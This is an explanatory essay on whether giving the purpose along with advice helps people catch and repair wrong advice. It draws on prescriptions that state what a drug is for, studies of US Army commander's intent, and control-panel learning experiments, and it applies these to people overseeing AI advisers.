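# Stating the purpose behind AI advice, and how people cope when the advice is wrong

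## What it means to give the purpose along with the advice

Advice can consist of an action alone, or it can also state what the action is for. Telling a driver to "change route" is a bare instruction, meaning an action or a verdict given without a reason. "Change route to avoid a possible bomb" is goal-anchored advice, which includes the aim so the driver can judge the action against it. Military officers, teachers and designers of automated systems have long been interested in this difference. It matters again now that AI systems propose actions and a person, the overseer, approves, corrects or stops them. The hypothesis is that people who know the purpose notice more wrong instructions and more often reach the goal some other way. This is plausible but far from settled, because a reason can also make a wrong instruction easier to accept.

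A doctor might want to treat a patient's gout with allopurinol, but by mistake the pharmacy receives an order for haloperidol, a drug for psychosis with a similar-sounding name. If the order is written as "haloperidol, one tablet a day", nothing about it looks odd, and the pharmacist fills it. But if the order includes the words "for gout", the pharmacist stops, knowing that haloperidol does nothing for gout. The pair of names comes from a pharmacist interviewed for *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* (Garada, McLachlan and colleagues, 2017).

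The added words "for gout" let the pharmacist detect that the advice is wrong. They also help with repair, which means reaching the goal another way after rejecting the advice. A pharmacist who reads them can call the doctor and suggest allopurinol. Without them, even a pharmacist who suspected a mistake would first have to find out what the patient has. The purpose also helps when the instruction is right but impossible to follow. If the pharmacy has run out of allopurinol, the pharmacist knows to look for another gout drug.

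The stated purpose helped the pharmacist catch the error only because the pharmacist already knew what each drug treats. A patient who has never heard of either drug would read "haloperidol, for gout" and take the tablet, perhaps with more confidence than if the label had given no purpose.

There is some evidence from pharmacies that the effect is real for trained readers. *Including the Reason for Use on Prescriptions Sent to Pharmacists* (Mercer, Carter and colleagues, 2021) found only nine relevant studies. In one, from a Saudi hospital, pharmacists had used the stated reason to identify 35% of the prescribing errors they flagged. That figure excludes the errors they missed, and some of the 35% might have been caught without the reason. *How do I keep myself safe?* (Whaley, Bancsi and colleagues, 2020) cites a more direct comparison from an earlier study, in which access to the reason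 nearly doubled the number of errors pharmacists detected.

### Four kinds of rationale

A rationale is any reason an adviser gives for its advice. Researchers also use the terms "explanation", "justification" and "transparency", often for different things, so an experiment on one may tell us little about another. The gout prescription could come with at least four rationales.

The advice could state the goal, such as "to prevent further attacks of gout". A goal describes what the action should bring about, so the reader can ask whether this action would do it, think of other actions that would, and check afterwards whether it happened. The 20 Canadian patients whom Whaley and colleagues interviewed thought about their medicines this way. They gave the reason for a drug as "to decrease my blood pressure" rather than "hypertension", and they valued knowing the reason because it helped them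 decide whether the drug was working or whether to stop taking it.

Advice could instead come with the fact that prompted it, such as "your uric acid is high". The patient can check this against the laboratory report but has to work out the aim alone, and the same fact might call for a drug, a change of diet or nothing at all. Advice often includes both a fact and a goal. "To avoid a possible bomb" states an aim and also says that there may be a bomb on the road, so an experiment in which a convoy-routing agent gives such reasons tests both at once.

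Advice could also explain how the drug, or the computer program recommending it, works. For a drug, the explanation might be "allopurinol slows the enzyme that makes uric acid"; for a program, it might be "the program gave most weight to kidney function". Research on AI advice has concentrated on explanations of the program. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 experimental results. In 18 of them, people saw a form of feature importance, which shows which inputs weighed most in the model's output. Seven more involved a written "rationale". None of the paper's labels for these explanations refers to a stated goal, so this large literature bears on the hypothesis only indirectly.

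Or it could include an argument that the verdict is right, such as "allopurinol is the standard choice, most patients tolerate it well, and it suits this case". An argument may contain facts worth checking, but it is meant to win agreement, and an adviser can usually write an equally fluent one for a wrong verdict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Written justifications can also raise compliance with the verdict they accompany.

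The best-known scheme for describing what a machine should show its operator divides the information differently. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them, and level 3 adds predicted outcomes with their uncertainty. A bare instruction and one that states its goal can therefore both count as level 1. An experiment that moves operators from level 1 to level 2 may be giving more reasoning to people who already knew the goal, in which case the result doesn't measure the value of knowing it.

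The kind of rationale quite possibly matters less than whether the person can check it against something they can see or know independently of the adviser. A pharmacist can check "for gout," for example, but almost nobody can check "because the model gave this option a high score."

Even a clear goal may not single out one action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday dilemmas built around this fact. In one, a parent asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. An adviser who cares about the children can recommend the family time, because being there is how a parent cares for them, or the promotion, because the money is. A goal rules out only the actions that the person can tell do not serve it. When the 121 participants chose which adviser they would ask, their most frequent choice (40% of selections) was one that reasoned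 from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. The study measured preference rather than error, and the dilemmas have no correct answers. Still, people can clearly like an adviser's reasons without agreeing with its decisions.

### Three ways for advice to go wrong

Haloperidol for gout is a case of the right goal with the wrong step, and so is the right drug at the wrong dose. A participant in the study by Garada and colleagues pointed out that doxycycline, an antibiotic, may require different doses for an acute infection, malaria and acne, so a pharmacist who does not know the condition may be unable to spot a wrong dose. Stating the goal should help most in cases like these, because people can see that the step does not fit the goal.

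Stating the wrong purpose exposes the mistake to people who know independently what the purpose should be, but makes it somewhat more credible to everyone else. Suppose a doctor mistakes an infected joint for gout and orders allopurinol "for gout". The drug fits the stated purpose, so a pharmacist who compares the two finds nothing wrong and has, if anything, more reason to fill the order than if it gave no purpose. Catching the mistake requires knowledge of the patient, which the patient may have. A person who has never had high blood pressure and gets a bottle labelled "to lower your blood pressure" has a warning that an unlabelled bottle would not have given.

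The remaining kind of error lies in the rationale itself. A rationale is unfaithful if it reports something other than what produced the advice, whether or not the advice is good. In medicine, for example, Mercer and colleagues report that some doctors in the Saudi hospital got past the compulsory reason field by typing stray characters. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, found that prescribers used workarounds to get through approval software. A doctor who picks whichever condition the software will accept has recorded a reason that played no part in the choice of drug.

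How much the faithfulness of an explanation matters is open to dispute. Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, it matters less than verification. A stated reason that lets the person confirm the answer is useful even if it isn't how the system reached that answer. That seems right for one prescription. But they also grant that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI system better over time, which matters a lot to anyone who oversees the same system through hundreds of decisions and wants to predict what it will do next. A faulty explanation can also do harm when the advice is right, because a person who spots the fault may reject a correct answer.

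### Counting acceptances and rejections

To find out whether a rationale protects anyone, an experimenter has to include some wrong advice and record what people do with it. Chen and colleagues set out five possible outcomes for an operator and an automated adviser. In plainer terms they come to this:

| The advice is | The person | Name of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts it | correct acceptance | success |
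| right | rejects it and adjusts badly | incorrect rejection | failure |
| wrong | accepts it | incorrect acceptance | failure |
| wrong | rejects it and adjusts well | correct rejection, with repair | success |
| wrong | rejects it and adjusts badly | correct rejection, failed repair | failure |

Many experiments cannot distinguish the last two rows because they use questions with two possible answers, so a person who rejects the wrong answer automatically lands on the right one. These experiments therefore cannot measure repair, which is half of what a stated purpose is supposed to help with. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) advises evaluators to look at recovery from errors as well as at confidence and trust.

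Incorrect acceptance is also broader than overreliance, which means following wrong advice when one could have done better without it. To establish overreliance, experimenters need some idea of what the person would have done alone, so they usually ask for an answer, show the advice, and then let the person revise. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a procedure of two or more steps. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance means starting with the correct answer and switching after seeing wrong advice. Researchers still disagree about whether it is overreliance when someone starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. An older convention counts this case, while a newer one excludes it because the advice may have changed nothing.

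The two-step method, in which people answer before seeing the advice, has drawbacks. People may cling to their first guess, and outside the laboratory they often see the advice before they have formed a view. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore prefer to analyse decisions in which the advice and the task arrive together. It can also be hard to blame people for accepting wrong advice. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it turns out wrong.

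The most common measure is overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. On its own, it can hide overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten decisions, where the AI gets seven right. Someone who accepts all ten recommendations scores 70%. Someone who accepts seven could score 100% by rejecting the three wrong ones, or as little as 40% by rejecting three correct ones.

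If an adviser is right 70% of the time, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 70% of it at random has an expected score of 58%. Accepting more advice, without judging it any better, adds four points of accuracy for every extra ten percentage points of acceptance. Any reason that makes people accept advice more often will therefore look like an improvement, provided the adviser is right more than half the time.

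In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with help from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with a written explanation that argued from that evidence. Overall accuracy was higher with the extra verdicts and explanations (66.9%) than with the overall verdict alone (61.8%), but people overrode fewer of the system's wrong verdicts (35.4%, compared with 43.8%), a decline that the accuracy figures don't show.

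The fullest version added both separate verdicts and written explanations, and the drop in overriding was associated mainly with the separate verdicts. Written explanations by themselves raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no detectable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without them and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance). All four groups did worse than the AI would have done alone, because participants rejected right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones.

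Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same distinction formally. They separate the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell one case from another. If stating the purpose works as the hypothesis predicts, it should reduce the second loss.

### A small model

A few lines of arithmetic help to keep these quantities separate. What follows is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the advice be right with probability p. A person wrongly rejects right advice with probability f and detects wrong advice with probability d. After any rejection, the person finds another way to the goal with probability r. Then:

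Success = p(1 − f(1 − r)) + (1 − p)dr

The first term covers right advice, which leads to failure only if the person rejects it and then finds no other route. The second covers wrong advice, where the person must both detect the mistake and repair it to succeed. The product dr matters most here, because noticing a mistake helps little if the person doesn't know what to do instead.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bare instructions, 80% are right (p = 0.8). The person rejects 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05), notices 20% of the wrong ones (d = 0.2), and recovers in 60% of both cases (r = 0.6). Of the 800 right instructions, the person rejects 40 and recovers from 24 of those rejections, so 784 end well. Of the 200 wrong ones, the person notices 40 and repairs 24, which brings the total to 808 successes.

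| The advice comes with | f | d | r | Success | Wrong advice accepted, per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (a bare instruction) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.808 | 160 |
| a useful goal | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.888 | 80 |
| a merely persuasive reason | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 | about 0.800 | 190 |

Most of the benefit of the useful goal comes from detection. Raising d alone to 0.6 would bring success to 0.856, while raising r alone to 0.8 would bring it only to 0.824. Raising both brings it to 0.888, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, because better repair also helps with the additional errors the person catches.

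The persuasive reason is more worrying. It makes the person slightly less likely to reject good advice and much less likely to catch bad advice. Incorrect acceptances rise from 160 to 190 out of 200, yet the success rate falls by less than one percentage point, which an experiment of ordinary size would probably miss. Once the adviser's accuracy, p, passes about 0.88, the persuasive reason produces a higher success rate than the bare instruction, even though the person still accepts 95% of the bad advice. The higher success rate is not reassuring if the remaining errors are the serious ones.

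The model leaves out a lot. It treats every failure as equally bad and uses one value of r for rejecting both right and wrong answers. A single value cannot hold in a two-option task, where rejecting a wrong answer always succeeds and rejecting a right one always fails. The probability of success in that case is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

The illustration's most important assumption is that the stated goal is right. Suppose instead that all 200 wrong instructions serve a mistaken goal, as with allopurinol for the infected joint. The step and the goal then agree, so let detection drop to 0.05 and repair to 0.6, as with the persuasive reason. Success falls to 0.798, slightly below the figure for the bare instruction. If only half of the wrong instructions serve a mistaken goal, success is 0.843. With these numbers, stating the goal helps until nearly nine in ten of the adviser's errors involve a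 mistaken goal, but that threshold depends on d and r being as high as the illustration assumes. Repair can also harm the person when the goal is wrong. A pharmacist who finds allopurinol out of stock and substitutes another gout drug is still treating gout instead of the infection.

Feather and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of systems that prompt or require prescribers to state what a drug is for. Prescribing became more appropriate in six of the eight studies that measured it, and error rates fell in both studies that counted them. Results for the accuracy of the stated purposes were less favourable.

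## Military orders with a stated intent: a study of four US Army battalions

A stated purpose mainly helps a pharmacist catch a mistake in a prescription, but in a military order it helps soldiers adapt when circumstances change. Even a faultless order can go out of date before anyone carries it out. Soldiers act on it hours or days after an officer writes it, on ground the officer may not be able to see, against an enemy who is trying to wreck the plan. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge and arrives to find it destroyed. The instruction alone is now useless, but if the order added that a supply column must cross the river by nightfall, the company commander can look for a ford.

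The US Army calls this added part the commander's intent. In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn describes it as the commander's account of why the operation is happening, how things should stand at the end, and how much risk is acceptable. Under the US Army's 1993 field manual, officers two levels below the commander had to understand the intent and were expected to be guided by it even when the plan no longer applied.

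Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph written at the Army's staff college, traces the practice of stating intent to the growth of armies since Napoleon, as battles became too large and spread out for one person to direct. Ryan also points out that besides knowing the purpose, subordinates must be willing and able to act alone. They must also have the authority to do so, because knowing the purpose of an order helps an officer little if the officer may not depart from it.

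*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares armies with nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where a distant supervisor also writes plans for people on the spot. It cites an earlier field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. In 78% of cases, the correct way to solve the problem departed from the plan. Studies of nuclear plants had found that operators sometimes kept following the rules when circumstances called for something else, and sometimes improvised without knowing enough to reach the goal. A stated intent ought to help with both problems, since it gives people a reason to depart from the plan and some direction once they do.

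### How Shattuck tested it

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who later taught at West Point, studied the use of stated intent in four active-duty battalions: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

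Shattuck read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the company from completing its assigned mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had completed its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that each battalion's intent statement gave enough information to guide the response in both situations.

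Each battalion commander explained how the company commanders should respond. The company commanders then worked through the reports aloud on videotape. Their battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched their intent. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented as neutral observers.

The sixteen company commanders had just spent a week planning from the order whose purpose they were supposed to apply. Each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them as matches (53%). Shattuck then struck out six. In three of these, the officer had reached the right action, staying put, by misreading the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That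 left 11 matches out of 32 (34%).

### Why so many missed

The officers who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Most of the unsuccessful officers never referred to the intent statement.

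The officers made various other mistakes. One decided to move the company to a new position it had no time to reach, so the enemy would have struck its flank on the way. A few would not act without more information. Some failed to consider enemy units they had been told about. Others kept to their assigned mission and procedures when an unexpected event on the next part of the battlefield put the larger objective at risk. Thinking about the purpose might well have helped the officers who kept to procedure, but it could not have helped the one who misjudged how long a move takes, just as "for gout" does not help a patient who has never heard of allopurinol.

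In some cases, the battalion and company commanders also disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. A subordinate who understands "delay" differently from the commander can read the intent carefully and still do the wrong thing.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not seem to match more often. With only 16 officers, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from familiarity.

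Some of the fault lay in how commanders wrote their intent statements. The Army taught them to include a purpose, a method and an end state, and Shattuck and Woods found that the method sections were often very specific. A detailed method helps only while the path it describes stays open. At the Army's training centre in California, Shattuck met a brigade commander who prided himself on writing proper intent statements but had filled most of one with tasks for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify his mission, the brigade commander replied irritably that if the battalion didn't get this right, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one.

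*Commander's Intent*, a US Army paper by Dotterer based on training exercises, describes the same habit among company commanders. They issued such long guidance under the heading of intent that nobody could easily tell the purpose from the plan. So many of Shattuck's officers were probably working from a purpose mixed with a good deal of instruction. A short reason such as "to avoid a possible bomb" might transfer better.

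### What 34% can and cannot tell us

Every company commander in Shattuck's study had an intent statement, so the study can't show how often officers with bare orders would have matched. The statements helped a great deal if that rate would have been 10%, but did nothing if it would have been 34%. The study does show that writing the purpose down often fails to get it across, even in an organisation that trains its officers to write and read such statements. It doesn't show that the purpose is worthless. The successful officers' habit of referring to the intent is only weak evidence of a benefit, because good officers may be more likely both to consult the order and to choose well.

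A group whose orders state no purpose at all would be hard to create. In the doctrine that Ryan quotes, a unit's mission consists of a task and its purpose, and commanders work out their own mission from the orders of the two levels above them. So deleting the intent paragraph would leave much of the purpose in place. An experimenter would have to remove it everywhere it appears, and experienced officers could probably still guess some of it.

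The standard for a match is also open to dispute. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist who reviewed the study for Stouffer and Farley, notes that the battalion commanders appear to have compared each response with the action they had in mind, when they could have asked whether it fell within their intent, which may leave room for several actions. The company that finds its bridge destroyed might use a ford or a ferry, and either could get the supplies across. By that standard, the three responses that Shattuck discarded as too different may have been good. Restoring them gives 14 of 32, or 44%, and some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected may also deserve to count. In *Mission Command*, Stewart (2009) later contrasted "problem solving" with "problem bounding" as approaches to command.

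Stewart's objection seems right, so 34% looks more like a cautious lower figure than a firm estimate. The three lucky matches should still be excluded, because an officer who reaches the right action by misreading the report has not shown that they understood the intent. Stewart describes a better test, which Geoffrey Hone and colleagues had proposed but not yet tried. The senior commander would judge only whether a subordinate's orders "use the available forces to best serve my intent".

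The sample is small. Treating the 32 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 52% around the 34% figure. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each officer gave two responses and the four officers in each battalion worked from the same order.

The study also tests only part of the hypothesis. The officers learned from situation reports that their mission was blocked or finished, so they mostly did not have to detect that the order no longer fitted. They had to find something better to do, which makes the study a rare test of repair. But they never had to catch an order that was wrong from the start, and the battalion commander's purpose was always sound. The results therefore don't show whether these officers would have noticed a mistaken purpose, or whether stating a mistaken purpose would have made them more willing to follow it.

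### Experiments that changed what people were told

Few experiments vary the intent statement, and the closest ones lack a comparison group given no stated intent. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, compared two intent statements in a gaming environment. One expressed the goal authoritatively, which the researchers expected would help people remember it and therefore share it more fully with their teammates. Teams given that version did significantly better on measures of team process, which is some evidence that wording matters. However, both versions stated an intent, and working together more smoothly does not necessarily make a team better at rescuing a failed plan.

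In an older experiment, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation. They varied the leader's briefing, whether teams were trained to work together, and whether the environment was routine or novel. Both the briefings and the training affected members' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the team performs its task. Teams with better models tended to communicate and perform better, and the link with performance was stronger in novel environments.

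The theory of commander's intent would predict this, since shared understanding should matter most when the usual plan stops working. But a briefing can contain much more than a purpose, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the rest.

Stewart also reviews a large multinational headquarters exercise that offers evidence closer to error detection. Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 participants to judge whether six statements about the commander's intent were true or false on each of four days. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better overall, entirely because they were better at spotting false statements. They tended to reject statements when unsure, but greater caution alone would also have made them reject more of the true statements, and they were no worse at recognising those than other teams were.

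Stewart suggests that people may need unstated knowledge to recognise what a commander does not want, because orders focus on what the commander does want. The psychologist Gary Klein found that only five of 35 US Army intent statements named an outcome to avoid. If Stewart is right, a stated purpose could help people recognise a good action but leave them poor at spotting a bad one, which would seriously limit its value when advice is wrong. This explanation is a conjecture, because Leggatt did not separate statements that followed from the written intent from those that depended on unstated knowledge.

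People can also misunderstand an intent without realizing it. In Leggatt's exercise, participants from countries where English was not the main language judged the statements less accurately than the others but were just as confident. They may have misunderstood the test statements rather than the intent. Agreement among colleagues is also weak evidence that they have understood the intent. In an Australian Army experiment, Peter Murphy asked commanders and their subordinates to rank four possible responses to an event by how well they fit the commander's intent. For one event, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but disagreed with their commander.

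Shattuck proposed that units practice by inventing surprises like those he had used, recording how the commander and subordinates would each respond, and watching the recordings together to find where their reasoning differed. Orvis and colleagues tested a similar scenario exercise that company commanders could run with their subordinate leaders. After two hours, the 166 soldiers, in 49 teams, interpreted the commander's intent more similarly. Talking through a few failed plans may therefore help more than polishing the written statement, though the study measured only agreement about the intent, not whether soldiers could act on it when a real plan broke down.

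## Learning to operate a device with and without an explanation

Shattuck's study had no comparison group, but a laboratory experiment on a much simpler task did. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to run a small control panel. Half learned the procedures by rote, and the other half first learned how the device worked.

Both groups knew the goal, which was to make a certain light flash, but only the explanation group knew how each step served it. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a bare instruction with goal-anchored advice. The rote group was more like the patient who reads "for gout" on the label but has never heard of the drug, and the explanation group was more like the pharmacist.

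The panel had a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. Kieras and Bovair told the explanation group that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector connected one accumulator or the other to the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. Three lights showed whether power was reaching the panel, the booster and the main accumulator, and the fourth flashed when the phasers fired. The group studied a diagram of this system and had to pass a quiz on it, which took 19 minutes on average.

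Everyone then learned the same ten procedures from the same computer program. Two were for a working device and eight for a device with a failed part. With some failures, the other accumulator could still fire the phasers. When nothing could, the right response was to report the fault and switch the device off.

The explanation group took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, and the rote group took 270. Over ten procedures that saved nearly 13 minutes, which is less time than the explanation had taken. The difference was reliable on only three of the ten procedures. One of the largest differences was on a procedure for a failed accumulator, which took the explanation group 137 seconds to learn and the rote group 380. In that procedure the learner has to switch to the other accumulator, and has little idea why without the diagram.

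### Dropping the useless steps

Kieras and Bovair deliberately put needless steps into four of the procedures. One dealt with a failed booster and had seven steps: switch on, select the main accumulator, press its firing button, report the fault, return the selector to neutral, switch off, and signal that the job is finished. But the booster's light stays dark when the power comes on, so trying to fire is pointless. A person who knows what the light means can switch on, report the fault, switch off, and signal that the job is finished.

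The three tests differed in what the experimenters asked for, and three of the 40 people did not come back for the last one. The last two columns below count only the quarter of trials in which a shorter version existed, and some of those figures are approximate.

| Test | Request | Correct, rote | Correct, explanation | Used shorter version, rote | Used shorter version, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
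| Right after training | do exactly as taught | 70% | 82% | 0% | 12% |
| Immediately after that | shorten where possible | 60% | 81% | 16% | 60% |
| A week later | none | 71% | 78% | 16% | 48% |

When asked to look for shortcuts, the explanation group used them almost four times as often as the rote group. Looking for shortcuts also seems to have made the rote group less accurate. Its accuracy fell by ten percentage points on that test and recovered a week later, when nobody asked for shortcuts, while the explanation group's accuracy hardly changed. So inviting people to depart from the instructions helped those who understood the device and probably harmed those who didn't.

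Even people who understood the device rarely skipped the useless steps when they were ordered to do exactly as taught. Ryan's point about officers who lack the authority to depart from an order applies here too.

Across the three tests, the explanation group got 80% of trials right and the rote group 67%. The explanation group was also faster, taking an average of 16.8 seconds to carry out a taught procedure correctly, compared with 20.1 seconds for the rote group. The significance tests for accuracy treated 1,872 responses as independent although they came from only 40 people, so the evidence for the seven-point gap after a week is weaker than it looks. The difference in shortcuts is much larger and harder to dismiss.

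The explanation made one error more common. Some people decided that the device could not work and reported a fault without pressing the firing button, when they should have pressed it. This error, a form of incorrect rejection, accounted for 28% of the explanation group's 174 errors (about 49) and 5% of the rote group's 300 (about 15). These people apparently knew enough to suspect, wrongly, that a step was pointless.

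The explanation also didn't stop most people from taking one pointless step. If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers still don't fire, the phasers have failed, so trying the other accumulator can't help. About 80% of the explanation group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. Both groups had practised several faults that switching accumulators fixed, and they seem to have turned switching into a rule.

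### Which part of the explanation helped

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the explanation helped because people could work out the steps from it, so in a second experiment they taught no procedures. Ten people, five in each group, had to think aloud as they figured out how to make the light flash. The explanation group did it on the first attempt in an average of 7.4 actions, and the route they chose requires at least seven. Four of the five people in the rote group first found the other route, which requires only five actions, but they took an average of 26.

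When parts began to fail, the rote group needed 23 actions per fault on its first run through the faults, while the explanation group needed nine. By its third run the rote group had caught up through trial and error, on a device where pressing the wrong button had no penalty. All five members of the rote group said at some point that the device was unreliable or random, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

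The explanation had combined an entertaining story, some invented physics, reasons for having each part, and an account of how the controls connected to the parts. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested the connections separately from the rest. Thirty people read about the connections, the story and physics, both, or neither, and then had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations. People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the story. Those who had only the story and physics needed 17.7, and those with neither needed 24.3. The last two groups did not differ reliably, but with five people in each, a modest benefit from the story and physics could easily have gone undetected.

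This result suggests that giving more reasons is not always better. People did just as well with the version without the story, which left out why each part was there, such as why the ship's power needed boosting, and gave the phasers the uninformative name "pulser". Once people knew the overall goal and how the parts were connected, learning the purpose of the individual parts had no measurable benefit.

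### Naming what a group of steps achieves

Richard Catrambone's experiments on subgoals come closer to testing a stated purpose. A subgoal is what a group of steps achieves on the way to the final answer, and textbook examples often leave it out. *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems* (Catrambone, 1994) describes a physics example in which a block hangs from three ropes tied in a knot. Students are told to analyse the forces on the knot, but not why. The reason is that the forces must all act on one point, and they do so only at the knot. A student who knows this can look for such a point in the next problem, even if it has no knot.

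Catrambone's first experiment used probability problems. In one example, scientists choose at random from 11 computers, and students must find the chance that the first three scientists get the computers with the lowest, second-lowest and third-lowest serial numbers, in that order. One group saw the numbers put into a formula, with an explanation of what they stood for. The other saw the formula and then a separate line for each choice, labelled with the event: 1/11 for the first scientist, 1/10 for the second and 1/9 for the third. Both solutions give 1/990, but the second shows that the method is to find the chance of each event and multiply.

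Some of the new problems changed the numerators of the fractions. In one, children choose coat hooks at random from a row of 17, and the seven tallest children must get the seven hooks nearest the door, in any order. The fractions are 7/17, 6/16, 5/15 and so on, whereas the numerator in the examples was always 1. Students who had seen the labelled events did reliably better on this part.

Other problems reversed the roles of people and objects. In one, a manager unpacks 14 chairs and randomly picks one of 11 secretaries to receive each, so the fractions should start from 11. Many students started from 14, because the fractions in the examples had started from the number of objects. The labelled group did 11 percentage points better on these problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

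The labels therefore seem to have shown students which part of the calculation to change, but it is less clear that they helped students understand what the numbers meant. The groups also learned different methods. Multiplying the chances of separate events works for both the computers and the coat hooks, while the formula works only for the computers, so some of the improvement may come from learning a more general method. Over three experiments, though, Catrambone found that students who had studied a subgoal were more likely to solve problems that required a new way of reaching it.

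School algebra shows why memorised steps fail so easily when the problem changes. Georgia Tech's *Easy as 1, 2, 3! Really?* (2018) contrasts 2x − 4 = 4x + 8 with 6x − 15 = 3x/4 + 2x. A student can solve the first by subtracting 2x, subtracting 8 and dividing by 2, but those steps do not solve the second. The subgoals of isolating the variable and simplifying apply to both. Margulieux, who gives the example, thinks the approach suits procedures and problems with knowable correct answers, which excludes much of what people ask advisers about.

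Even there, labels do not always improve transfer. When 138 undergraduates learned to build an app from videos, those whose videos included subgoal labels solved new problems no better than the others. Teachers still have reason to try them, and the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Subgoal Labels*, a recent teaching guide, suggests using generative AI to write them. The AI can be wrong about the purpose of a step it labels.

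### From the purpose of a step to a repaired procedure

Kieras (1985) wrote a computer program to work out how knowing what a step is for helps someone fix a procedure for the control panel. The program, described in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, held the block diagram and about 50 rules. It looked for a path that would carry power from the source to the part that needed it, listed the control settings that would open the path, and tried them. If that failed, it used the indicator lights to work out which part was at fault and looked for another path. The pattern of its reasoning accounted for a reasonable share of the variation in how long people paused between actions.

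A person can use the same search to check somebody else's instructions. The firing button releases stored energy, so pressing it is pointless if the booster's light is dark, and the person can skip that step. If the instructions leave out the selector, a person tracing the path will find a gap between the accumulators and the phasers that only setting the selector can close. Someone who has forgotten the whole procedure can rebuild it the same way, starting from the light that is supposed to flash.

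The experiments support some parts of this account better than others. The shortcuts show that people removed needless steps. Kieras and Bovair never taught a procedure with a step missing, but in their second experiment they in effect left out every step, and the explanation group worked them out. The evidence that people rebuild forgotten procedures is less direct. People who could work out a procedure also remembered more after a week, as we would expect if people use inference when memory fails. They were also faster, which is harder to explain this way because working out a step should take longer than remembering it. Perhaps having a reason for a step also makes it easier to recall.

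All of this depends on having something to check. The secondary accumulator had no light, so even people who fully understood the device could not tell that the accumulator had failed until they pressed the button and nothing happened.

### Where explanations did not help

Before these experiments, several researchers had tried to show that people learn text editors better if they know how the software works. According to Kieras, almost all of those attempts failed, probably because the explanations were too general for anyone to work out the commands from them. In one word processor, for example, the command for leaving the program was "EUN", an arbitrary choice that no one could work out from an explanation of computing. Other procedures are so easy that an explanation doesn't help; people can make telephone calls without knowing how an exchange works.

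The control-panel results also differ from cases of wrong advice. An inefficient procedure still works and takes only a few extra seconds. The experimenters asked people to look for more efficient procedures, whereas someone given a bad instruction usually has no warning that it is wrong. The explanation was also always true. Kieras and Bovair caution that someone who learns a device's workings incorrectly may do worse than someone who never learned them, and a couple of people in their second experiment did misunderstand where the selector sat in the flow of power.

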